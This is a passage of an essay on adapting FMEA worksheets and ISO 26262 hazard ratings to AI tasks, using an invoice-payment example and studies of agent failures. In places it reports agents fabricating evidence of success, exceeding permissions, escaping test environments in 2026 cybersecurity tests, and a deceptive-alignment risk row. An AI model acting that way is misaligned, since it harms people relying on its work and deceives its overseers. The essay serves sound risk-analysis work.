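# Adapting FMEA and ISO 26262 to the Risk Assessment of AI-Driven Tasks

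## What FMEA and ISO 26262 do, and what counts as an AI task

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a product or process can fail. A team goes through the parts or steps one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, records the causes, effects and existing safeguards for each failure, and rates every entry for risk. ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard's procedure for rating risk is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Carmakers use both FMEA and ISO 26262, often on the same component.

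Engineers did not design FMEA or ISO 26262 for AI, but people who hand work to an AI system face questions close to the ones these methods were built to answer: how far a mistake would spread, whether the system has good information for the job, whether anyone would notice a failure, and whether anyone could undo it. These four questions do not seem to appear together in any published standard, so the pairing with the older ratings is new here, and each match needs to be justified.

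### The FMEA worksheet

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator, traces the term FMEA to a 1949 Department of Defense procedure. The Department of the Army's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2006) credits NASA with the invention, but NASA was not founded until 1958. Ford brought the method into car making in the 1970s, after the scandal over fires in its Pinto model, and hospitals, food processors and software firms have since adopted it.

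A worksheet has one line for each cause of each failure mode. Ford's *DFMEA* (2008), a design FMEA for the steering system of a 2005 vehicle programme, is a draft full of working notes, which makes it a fair picture of the method in use. Its line on corrosion runs like this:

| Column | What the team writes there | Ford's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the part or system should do | Give the driver directional control |
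| Failure mode | How it fails to do that | Complete loss of steering control |
| Effect | What follows for the vehicle or its user | No directional control |
| Severity | How bad the effect is | 10 |
| Cause | Why the failure happens | Corrosion |
| Occurrence | How often the cause arises | 3 |
| Current controls | What already prevents or detects it | Supplier's recommendation, vehicle corrosion test, salt spray on gear and linkage |
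| Detection | How likely the failure is to escape those controls | 3 |
| Risk priority number | Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 |
| Action | What to change | Better corrosion protection on the linkage studs |
| Result | New ratings after the change | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

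Each rating is on a scale from 1 to 10, so the RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000. A higher number is worse on all three scales, but newcomers get detection backwards. In *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a guide to rating process FMEAs, a detection rank of 1 means that the current controls are almost certain to detect the failure.

After Ford's engineers coated the studs, severity stayed at 10, as it should, because the coating doesn't reduce the harm if a driver loses the steering. Occurrence fell from 3 to 2. Detection also fell from 3 to 2, although the entry lists only the coating and no new test. These ratings are a team's judgement, and the drop in detection is hard to explain from the entry alone.

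Another line in the same sheet covers steering that pulls or drifts because a worker set a tie rod end at the wrong angle during wheel alignment. Severity is only 6, but the cause is common (7), and no current controls are listed, so detection is rated 8. The RPN is therefore 336. Ford added an alignment tool interlocked with the acceptance check, which reduced the RPN to 24. The drift's original RPN was more than three times that of a total loss of steering. Such results are one reason engineers dispute the arithmetic and why the FMEA handbook that US and German carmakers have shared since 2019 drops the RPN.

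A Department of the Army manual uses a pump to show the difference between a failure mode and its cause. Pumping no water, too much water or too little are failure modes, while motor failure, loss of power and low voltage are causes. The manual describes two ways to fill in the first column. In the functional approach, the team lists what each system should do, which is possible before anyone has picked the parts. In the hardware approach, it lists the actual parts, such as motors, bearings and windings. The manual adds a second stage, criticality analysis (the C in FMECA), in which the team ranks failure modes by failure rate and severity, using data if it has any and its own judgement if not.

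Ford's sheet has a single column for effects. Many military and aerospace worksheets split it into a local effect on the part and an end effect on the whole system. The Reliability Analysis Center, a US defence centre for reliability data, defines the method in terms of effects on both equipment and system performance. On a split worksheet, the corrosion line might list a broken stud as the local effect and a driver who cannot steer as the end effect. The distance between the two effects matters for AI work, where the local effect is often one wrong figure in a file and the end effect appears in another department.

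The Army manual calls for an FMEA team made up of a design engineer, an operations manager, a maintenance manager and a technician, led by someone who has done an FMEA before. According to *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, members whose ratings fall in adjacent categories may average them, so a 2 and a 6 become a 4. If the ratings are more than one category apart, the whole team has to reach consensus, even if only one person disagrees.

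### The hazard analysis in ISO 26262

A HARA, by contrast, starts with the vehicle on the road. The current edition of the relevant part is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO lists as due for revision. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not the systems' nominal performance. A related standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough.

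In a HARA, a team rates hazardous events. A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone. Becker and colleagues applied the procedure to ordinary hydraulic brakes with antilock, traction and stability control. They identified nine vehicle-level hazards, such as unintended deceleration, and built 201 driving situations from six variables: speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians. For each hazardous event, a team first works out what crash could follow and then assigns three classes.

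| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
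| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Severity covers only bodily harm. One method in an annex to the standard bases it on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 0 to 6. Under this method, S3 means a more than 10 per cent probability of an injury of grade 5 or 6. Controllability concerns whether the people involved, including passengers and bystanders as well as the driver, can avoid the harm by reacting in time. A higher class means they have less chance of avoiding it.

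Exposure in ISO 26262 is the probability of being in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. It is easy to confuse with the occurrence rating in an FMEA, which measures how likely the cause of a failure is. A team doing a HARA takes the malfunction as given. For brake failure, the team estimates how often a car is in traffic where failing brakes would kill someone, not how often the brakes fail.

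The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict development must be. QM (quality management) means that no ASIL applies and ordinary quality processes are enough. Each cell below gives the results for C1, C2 and C3, in that order.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
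| **S2** | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| **S3** | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

Adding the three class numbers gives the ASIL: a sum of 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, while 6 or less is QM. This rule reproduces all 36 results in the table, but it does not apply when a class is 0. S3, E4 and C0 also add up to 7, but the table has no column for C0 because an event that people can generally control needs no ASIL. Half of the 36 results are QM and only one is D, which requires potentially fatal harm, a common situation and a driver who can do little or nothing to prevent the harm.

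In one of Becker and colleagues' cases, a driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h, in heavy traffic, on a good road with moderate bends, and the car loses control of its forward motion. It may hit another vehicle or a stationary object. They rate severity S3 because someone may die, controllability C3 because the driver can do little, and exposure E4 because such situations can make up more than a tenth of driving time. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

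The second example is an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at 100 to 130 km/h, during which stability control fails to step in and the car begins to yaw. Severity and controllability are again S3 and C3. But drivers seldom swerve and brake hard at such speeds, so exposure is only E2, the sum is 8 and the ASIL is B. The crash would be as severe as in the first example. Because a hazard with a low ASIL can still be fatal, the ASIL does not measure harm.

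*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of typical ASIL ratings. Unintended airbag deployment is rated D, some kinds of unintended braking or acceleration are rated C, failed brake lights are rated B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is rated A.

When a hazard has different ASILs in different situations, the most severe one applies. The safety goal for that hazard takes on this ASIL, and so do the detailed requirements derived from the goal. One such goal is to prevent insufficient braking under all operating conditions. Becker and colleagues derived 198 detailed requirements for the brakes they analyzed.

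Analysts can disagree about the inputs to this procedure. For unintended propulsion, one analyst in the braking study rated a high-speed scenario C2 and another rated it C3, and they never agreed. In that scenario, a difference of one class changes the resulting ASIL by one letter. Industry bodies try to reduce such disagreement by publishing shared worked examples. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) provides them for collision hazards from motion control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. That scope is narrow even for cars, and the examples don't help an analyst rate a wrong bank transfer.

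### Working up from parts and down from hazards

The braking study used both methods. The team began with the HARA, rating unintended deceleration ASIL D without reference to which component might be at fault. It then did a functional FMEA, working up from component failures. In one entry, the brake control module commands too much pressure to the rear wheels, and the listed causes include a short circuit, a firmware crash and a fault in the logic that arbitrates between competing brake requests. Across the system, the team found 86 failure modes and 195 potential faults, which it used to write the safety requirements.

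HARA and FMEA also treat safeguards differently. Becker and colleagues ignored redundant sensors and similar protections when they rated the hazards, because a HARA is meant to establish how much protection the vehicle needs. In an FMEA, the team rates the protection the vehicle actually has, which requires a concrete design. Because their brake system was generic, they had no data for rating occurrence or detection, so they stopped after the first four of the usual seven FMEA steps.

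Much the same order makes sense for AI work. A manager can ask what harm a job could do, and how much checking it needs, before choosing a system. The worksheet comes later, once the model, instructions, software tools and human reviewers are in place and there are controls to rate.

### What counts as an AI task

An AI task is a bounded piece of work given to an AI system, with stated inputs, permitted actions, an expected result and someone who relies on that result. This working definition comes from neither FMEA nor ISO 26262. The closest concept in either is ISO 26262's item definition, which describes the system under study and comes before the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

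Suppose a company has an AI system process supplier invoices. The inputs are the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record in the accounts database. The system may read all three and write a draft payment, but it may not release money. The expected result is a draft with the right amount and bank account, and the clerk who checks and releases the day's payments each afternoon relies on it. An instruction like "keep the accounts in order" would not qualify as a task because it doesn't limit the system's actions or describe a result that anyone could check, so the company would first have to divide it into smaller tasks.

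Now suppose the company lets the system release payments itself. The model (the trained program inside the system) and the invoices are the same, and the system presumably misreads account numbers about as often as before. But a misread number now sends money to a stranger before anyone has looked at it. A rating for the model alone would miss how this one new permission changes the spread of the error, the chance of noticing it and the chance of getting the money back.

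Car engineers reached a similar view long ago. Becker and colleagues note that the same hazard can have different ASILs in different situations and systems. Unintended yaw can have a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because a driver with faulty brakes can presumably still steer. The rating therefore depends on the combination of component, situation and what the driver can still do to avoid harm.

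When a driverless vehicle fails, it should fall back on a safe manoeuvre such as pulling over, and its makers will want to quote a success rate for that manoeuvre. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate counts as evidence only if the claim also states the operating conditions, the kind of fault, the state of the scene, the manoeuvre and the time allowed. A model's benchmark score is also a success rate, and it is usually reported without most of the conditions that matter to the clerk with the invoices.

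A component's label can also understate its risk. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated unintended activation QM, effectively no safety rating, because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. But the feature depends on perception software to determine whether a road is suitable, and if the software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. A parallel analysis under the SOTIF standard rated that hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so the software could contribute to a serious injury despite the QM rating.

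A real objection to rating tasks one by one is that separate worksheets, even if each is reasonable, would not reveal a weak point the tasks share. If a company uses one model for a hundred tasks, a flaw in the model affects all of them. Model-level testing is the natural place to look for such flaws. A sensible compromise is to rate each task but record the model and its version in the task's description, so that a known flaw can be traced to every task that depends on it. A new model version would then reopen the rating.

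### How the old ratings match the four questions

Detection and observability match most closely. Observability is how far a failure shows up in signals that a person or program actually checks, and a detection rating likewise depends on the controls a team has in place. They differ mainly in timing. The detection controls in Ford's sheet are tests before sale, such as salt spray and durability driving. An AI task can go wrong whenever it is used, so the check has to catch the faulty output before someone acts on it.

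Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects of an action. Controllability in ISO 26262 is a partial precedent, but it concerns a driver's reaction before harm occurs rather than correction afterward. Shinde and colleagues point out that the controllability classes also assume an attentive driver, and for driverless vehicles they substitute the vehicle's own ability to hand over to a fallback in time. An AI task that runs overnight likewise has nobody watching it.

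Severity only partly covers how far an error spreads, because it rates the final effect and not error propagation, the route by which a small mistake becomes a large one. ISO 26262's severity scale also counts only injuries, so a wrong payment would be rated S0 whatever the amount.

Context quality, meaning how complete, correct, current and relevant the system's information is, has the weakest matches in FMEA and ISO 26262. FMEA's occurrence rating can cover any cause of failure, and poor context is only one of several. Exposure in ISO 26262 is an even weaker match because it measures how often a situation arises, and a system may have perfect information in a rare situation but records that are two years out of date in a daily one.

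| Rating in FMEA or ISO 26262 | Question about the AI task | Match | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (FMEA) | Will anyone notice the failure? (observability) | Close | Detection often rests on tests before release; an AI task also needs checks on each output in use |
| Controllability (ISO 26262) | Can anyone undo the effects? (reversibility) | Partial | Controllability is about averting harm in time and assumes an attentive person |
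| Severity (both) | How far does the error spread? (error propagation) | Partial | Severity covers the final effect and leaves out the route to it; ISO's classes cover only injuries |
| Occurrence (FMEA) | How good is the context? (context quality) | Loose | Occurrence is the frequency of any cause, and poor context is only one cause |
| Exposure (ISO 26262) | How good is the context? (context quality) | Loose | Exposure is how often a situation arises, whatever information the system has in it |

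## Listing the ways an AI task can fail

Ford's engineers could start their worksheet from a parts list, but a trained model doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs that a manager could inspect. A team can still use the functional approach in the Army manual, which is to write down what should happen at each stage of the task and then ask how that stage can go wrong.

### Splitting the task into stages

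Most AI tasks pass through six stages: the system receives the request, gathers context, plans, acts, checks the result and hands it over. No standard prescribes this division, and a team can merge or split stages to suit the job. For each stage, the team writes a sentence on what the stage should achieve, then asks whether the system could leave something out, get the content wrong, work on the wrong target, work at the wrong time or exceed its permissions.

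FMEA teams list possible failures using prompts called guide words, such as "missing" and "incorrect". "Excess of authority" is a less familiar guide word because it doesn't apply to mechanical parts such as a steering linkage. It does apply to an agent (an AI system that carries out several steps and acts through software tools), which may have much wider permissions than its task requires.

For the invoice task, one line per stage might look like this:

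| Stage | What it should achieve | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Establish which invoice to process and under what limits | Omission: the system drops a note to hold payment until the goods arrive |
| Gather context | Find the current purchase order and supplier record | Wrong target: it opens the record of a supplier with a similar name |
| Plan | Put the steps in a workable order | Wrong time: it drafts the payment before comparing the invoice with the order |
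| Act | Write one draft payment | Excess of authority: it changes bank details in a database that it may only read |
| Check | Compare the draft with the invoice and the order | Omission: it confirms that every field is full, but not that the account number is right |
| Hand over | Give the clerk the draft and any doubts about it | Wrong content: it reports a match that it never made |

Six stages and five questions give thirty combinations, many of which will produce nothing worth recording. The question about targets is still worth asking. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of multilingual agents, sorts failed runs by outcome and puts collateral edits in a separate category. Such edits made up a substantial share of failures for every agent tested, including the stronger ones.

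The wording of the middle column determines what counts as a failure. If the hand-over stage's function is to "produce a draft payment", a system that stops at an unreadable scan and asks the clerk for help has failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count that behaviour as a success, and they count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. A team that agrees with them has to write both points into the function before it lists failures.

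How finely to split a task is less settled. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that even researchers are unsure about the smallest unit of an agent's run worth labelling. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, defines a step as one round of reasoning followed by one action, and the median failed run had 27 steps. A worksheet with a line for every step would be long, and it would no longer match the task when the agent took a different route on the next run. Stages vary less between runs, and it makes sense to split one further only where its actions need different permissions or different people rely on the results.

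With the stages in place, the team can fill in the rest of the left-hand side. For the supplier with a similar name, the local effect is a draft with the wrong bank account, and the end effect is a payment to the wrong firm. One cause might be that the system searches by name instead of supplier number, and another that the purchase order still carries the firm's pre-merger name. These causes need separate lines because their frequencies and remedies differ.

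### A worksheet for building the model

In 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and other engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland published a process FMEA for machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA* divides model building into eleven steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from use. Its template comes with the steps, failure modes, causes and recommended practices filled in. A team using the template rates severity, occurrence and detection for its own model.

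Three rows cover preprocessing, the step in which engineers clean and transform raw data before training:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data processing | Poor handling of missing values | Standard cleaning procedures |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data processing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling | Automated feature engineering (building the variables the model learns from) |
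| Too little | Insufficient data processing | Inadequate feature engineering | Records of every transformation |

The failure mode is the same in all three rows, so the guide words classify causes. The practices also vary in usefulness. Recording every transformation helps an engineer trace a bad one afterwards but doesn't improve the feature engineering.

Poor handling of missing values appears as a "potential failure" in the paper's text and as a cause in its template. Both labels are reasonable, because the same event is a failure of the cleaning step and a cause of failure in the finished model. Whether something counts as a failure mode or a cause depends on what the worksheet covers.

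This worksheet helps a team find where a weakness could enter a model during development, so it suits a company that trains its own perception software. The company with the invoices presumably bought its model and can't see how the supplier cleaned the data, so it can't use most of the rows. It can still use some of the later ones, such as the row about having no way to return to an earlier version after a bad update. Schmitt and colleagues have yet to show that the method improves a real model, and they list a proof of concept as future work.

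### A worksheet for the system in use

The AI-FMEA of Pan and colleagues starts from the deployed system and sorts failures into four levels.

- **Component:** the model, data, retrieval or infrastructure fails, for instance with a wrong prediction or a broken connection to a tool.
- **Operational loop:** the system picks the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, skips a check or retries without limit, even though each output may look plausible.
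- **Agentic conduct:** the system's actions violate authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight requirements.
- **Network and governance:** the trouble lies in how several agents connect or how people oversee them.

The operational loop and agentic conduct are easy to confuse. The loop level covers whether the system followed its checking and stopping rules, and the conduct level covers whether the resulting actions stayed within its authority. One incident can involve all four levels. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents found a network path out of the test environment (component), kept going past the intended boundary (loop) and affected real systems (conduct). The incidents also exposed weak oversight of the tests (governance).

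The summary worksheet has twelve failure modes. These four give a fair idea of it:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or environment failure | Component, loop | Timeouts, changed interfaces | Spikes in tool errors, longer runs | Health monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Poisoned or "zombie" memory | Loop | Old entries never expire, conflicts stay unresolved | Reuse of stale entries | Filtering, expiry, a veto on contradictions |
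| Unsafe actions | Loop, conduct | Ambiguous procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Actions outside the task's scope, attempts at destructive commands | Minimal permissions, independent approval, rollback |
| Information loss between agents | Network | Summaries, free-form messages | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Structured messages, source excerpts, fewer handoffs |

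A team can use the worksheet to look up where in a running system a failure arises and which signals would reveal it. The signals column relates directly to observability, and the rollback entries relate to reversibility. But the worksheet has no ratings and no column for effects, so a team can't rank the rows as they stand. Some entries are also oddly placed. For example, a missing rollback makes the damage from an unsafe action harder to undo, but it doesn't cause the action.

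An example from Pan and colleagues shows why a list of components isn't enough. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation. The error is easy to see on a worksheet organised by stages, because the gather-context stage should have found the current procedure but found an old one. The levels are still worth recording in an extra column, since they suggest who should fix the problem.

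The model-building, system and task sheets are also linked, because the failure mode on one sheet becomes the cause on the next. Suppose engineers handled missing values badly during training, and the model learned to fill blanks with plausible guesses. In use, it generates unsupported text. In the invoice task, it completes a smudged account number with invented digits. Only the task sheet covers the effect on the payment.

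### What studies of agents' runs add

Both published worksheets draw on engineers' knowledge of what tends to go wrong. Several research groups have instead read records of agents at work and classified the errors they found. They usually report how well the people classifying the errors agreed as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

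*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, the best-known scheme. Six experts derived its 14 failure modes by reading about 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together. Three people then labelled 15 runs, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round until they agreed. A language model labelled the full set of 1,642 runs.

Zhao and colleagues studied single coding agents that work through a command line. They labeled each failed run by what triggered the decisive error, not by the error's final symptom. A model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, drew more than half their runs from the MAST collection but looked instead for local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own.

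| Study | Runs coded | Agreement | Most common types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 | Kappa 0.88 among people; 0.77 between model and people | Step repetition 15.7%, mismatch between reasoning and action 13.2%, not recognising when to stop 12.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label | False premise 30.7%, knowledge gap 24.0%, neglected specification 14.9% |
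| Huang, Narechania and Sinha | 1,828 | Both human auditors kept 64 of 73 errors marked by a model | Failed tool use 24.5%, wrong action 23.0%, unnecessary action 16.4% |

The agreement figures probably overstate the real agreement. The 0.88 comes from people who had just spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. The model that labelled the rest had an accuracy of 94 per cent but found only 77 per cent of the failures that people had marked. High accuracy is easy to achieve when most of the 14 modes are absent from most runs. In the coding study, both reviewers started from the same draft, which must have made their answers somewhat more similar.

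Other groups have found labeling failures harder. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted failures into only four categories derived from MAST and reached a kappa of 0.62 on the main category. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports first-round agreement of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models asked to label whole debates directly were unreliable, especially with fine-grained labels. A company's own team should expect disagreements too, and should attach the relevant log excerpt to each label so that members can check the evidence.

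The six stages do not cover step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, or failure to recognise when to stop. An agent can perform each stage correctly and still do either. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts such failures in a separate group, which covers loops, missed endings and premature endings. In *WorldBench*, hitting the step limit accounted for up to 43 per cent of one small model's failures. A stage-based worksheet therefore needs an extra line for the task as a whole, to specify when the work is finished and the maximum number of attempts.

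The check stage also needs close attention, even though it comes near the end. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that passed its review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification made up about 17 per cent of the failures they recorded. When they added a check against the overall goal to one system, its task success improved by 15.6 per cent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) later applied the 14 modes to failed runs on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and found that verification failures were still common.

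Successful runs are also worth reviewing, because a team that reads only failed runs would miss errors that happened to do no harm this time. Huang, Narechania and Sinha found local errors in 54.3 per cent of successful runs, compared with 75.2 per cent of failed ones.

These percentages should not go straight into an occurrence column. They are shares of recorded errors, not the chance that a task will fail. They also depend heavily on the system. Much of the MAST data comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, and even within that data, one system failed mostly by stopping too early and another by repeating itself. Accounts of the same work also give different figures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) quotes about 42 per cent for design failures and 37 per cent for failures between agents, while the percentages in the MAST paper add up to about 44 and 32. The names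 of the modes are useful as prompts, but the team should count failures in its own runs to estimate occurrence.

### When a row names a symptom

The AI-FMEA lists "hallucination" as a failure mode, and *MASIF* lists it as an error type that accounts for 15.3 per cent of the errors. The term usually means that a model has produced something its sources don't support. It works as a label for sorting logs, but using it as a line in a worksheet causes problems in nearly every column.

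Suppose the invoice team writes "hallucinated account number". The clerk sees a number that doesn't belong to the supplier, but at least three different events could lie behind it:

| Stage | Failure mode | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather context | The system reads an outdated supplier record | Nobody removed the old record | Mark one record as current |
| Act | The system invents digits that it can't read | Smudged scan, and no instruction for unreadable fields | Require a blank and a warning |
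| Hand over | The system reports a match after the database search failed | Nothing compares the report with the search log | Generate the match result from the log |

The number in the outdated record came from a real source, so it isn't a hallucination, but the clerk can't tell that from the draft. If an old record, a bad scan and a failed search share a line, the team has to give all three one occurrence rating and may choose a remedy, such as a better model, that does nothing about the old record. Cemri and colleagues make the same point about missing information. One agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation.

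Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that invented results often follow from an earlier error. In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, and 84 per cent of those fabrications began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. A control aimed only at fabrication would usefully give the company a more truthful report, but the job would already have failed, so the original error needs its own line in the list of failures.

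One of their cases shows that a symptom can reveal little about its cause. An agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message saying that the program wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. Listing this failure as "treats a missing program as a refusal of permission" rather than "folder in the wrong place" would lead a team to make the agent test its permissions before changing the plan, instead of checking file locations.

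*AgentAtlas* (2026) extends an earlier scheme that gave each failed run a single label. It adds one label for the kind of mistake, such as a wrong tool or a missed constraint, and another for the impact, such as a privacy leak. These roughly correspond to FMEA's failure mode and effect. Having to fill in both makes it harder to record "data leak" without also identifying the mistake behind it.

Even a complete row can be too broad to use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example with the failure mode "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals but does not. The cause is training that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action leading to economic or physical damage. A developer might start an investigation from that row. Someone responsible for invoices couldn't rate it, because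 the effect could be anything from a bad payment to a disaster.

Symptoms still belong in the column for detection signals, because they are usually the first thing anyone notices. An unfamiliar account number, for example, can prompt a search for the cause. Sometimes the search will find nothing, because a model can get a digit wrong even with a clear scan, a current record and good instructions. No list will anticipate every such error, but "wrong digit despite a clear scan and a current record" is still a workable failure mode, since the company can run a thousand old invoices through the system and count how often this happens.

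## Error propagation: how far a mistake travels and how much harm it does

An FMEA can record a failure's next-level effect on the assembly around the part, as well as its local effect on the part and its end effect on the whole system. When the corroded stud in Ford's worksheet breaks, the next-level effect is that the steering linkage stops turning the wheel.

AI tasks have no assemblies, so the levels need translating. A workable version treats the local effect as the wrong content in one step's output. The next-level effect is the first thing another step, system or person does with that content, and the end effect is what happens to whoever relies on the result or bears its cost. For the invoice task:

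| Failure | Local effect | Next-level effect | End effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misreads a digit | One draft has the wrong account number | The clerk releases the payment | A stranger has the money and the supplier is unpaid |
| It opens the record of a supplier with a similar name | One draft names the wrong firm | The ledger marks the invoice as paid | The supplier stops deliveries over a debt missing from the company's books |
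| It overwrites a supplier's bank details | One database field is wrong | Every later draft for that supplier copies the field | Months of payments go astray |

The local error in the last row is as small as the one in the first, but it does more damage because other work uses the field.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The local effects were a wrong name in the directory and a misdirected message. At the next level, the agent acted as though Turner had received the question. The end effects were that nobody copied the code or started the server, and that the account kept its false name after the run was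 over. A worksheet that covered only the expected result would omit the false name.

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the original mistake to the visible failure. In the 88 runs where they could measure the mistake's position, it typically entered 18 per cent of the way through. Agents then reused the wrong information a median of five times before the run failed. Usually, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. Misread observations travelled further than invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps against 5.

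A language model did the annotation, and no group of people has yet checked it. The runs took place in sandboxes and harmed no outside systems, so the study is good evidence about how errors move between agents but not about how they reach a bank or a customer.

### Severity when nobody is injured

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software deployment reactivated old code. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses the case as its main illustration of a failure that spread faster than people could stop it. The incident would be rated S0 on the ISO 26262 severity scale because nobody was hurt, and an S0 event needs no ASIL.

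Pan and colleagues give two smaller cases that involve AI. A Deloitte Australia report for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, and the firm agreed to a partial refund. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the dispute went to a tribunal. Both would also be S0 on the ISO scale.

One solution is to keep the four classes and ISO's definitions for injuries, and add definitions for other kinds of harm. No standard sets the thresholds below, and a company would have to adjust them to its own work.

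| Class | Financial harm | Legal harm | Informational harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Only the time to redo the work | None | Nobody relies on the false information |
| S1 | A loss that the victim can absorb from ordinary income | An apology or correction settles the matter | Someone relies on false information for a minor decision |
| S2 | A loss that forces the victim to borrow or miss other payments | A refund claim, fine or adverse ruling | A false record decides someone's job, loan or benefits, or private data reach an outsider |
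| S3 | Insolvency, or loss of a home or livelihood | Loss of a licence, criminal liability or wrongful detention | False or leaked information seriously harms many people or puts someone in danger |

Severity depends more on the victim's position than on the company's. A misdirected £5,000 payment is an S1 loss for a large buyer, but it may be S2 for a small supplier that needed the money for wages. If a failure causes several kinds of harm, the most severe class applies, much as the most severe ASIL applies to a hazard in a car.

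Putting a fine and a forced loan in the same row is a value judgement. Srivastava and Sah point out that any comparison across fields needs a common scale for things as different as money, days of harm to patients and hours of downtime. Classes avoid putting a price on each harm, but someone still has to decide which harms are equally bad, and the finance team shouldn't decide that alone.

Average harm is also a poor guide to risk. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents do little harm while a few are catastrophic, so the average can be low even when the worst case is severe. It makes sense to rate the worst outcome the team finds credible and to write the usual outcome next to it.

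### How errors accumulate along a chain

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, starts from the simplest model of a chain. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

P(success) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The chance of success falls to one half at ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the success rate per step. That is about 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark of single questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

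In this model nobody ever repairs anything. To add repair, let q = 1 − p be the chance that a step introduces an error, and let c be the chance that any later step catches and corrects it. An error from the last step has no later steps to pass, so it always survives. An error from the step before survives with probability 1 − c, one from the step before that with probability (1 − c)², and so on back to the first step. Adding these up gives the expected number of errors that reach the end:

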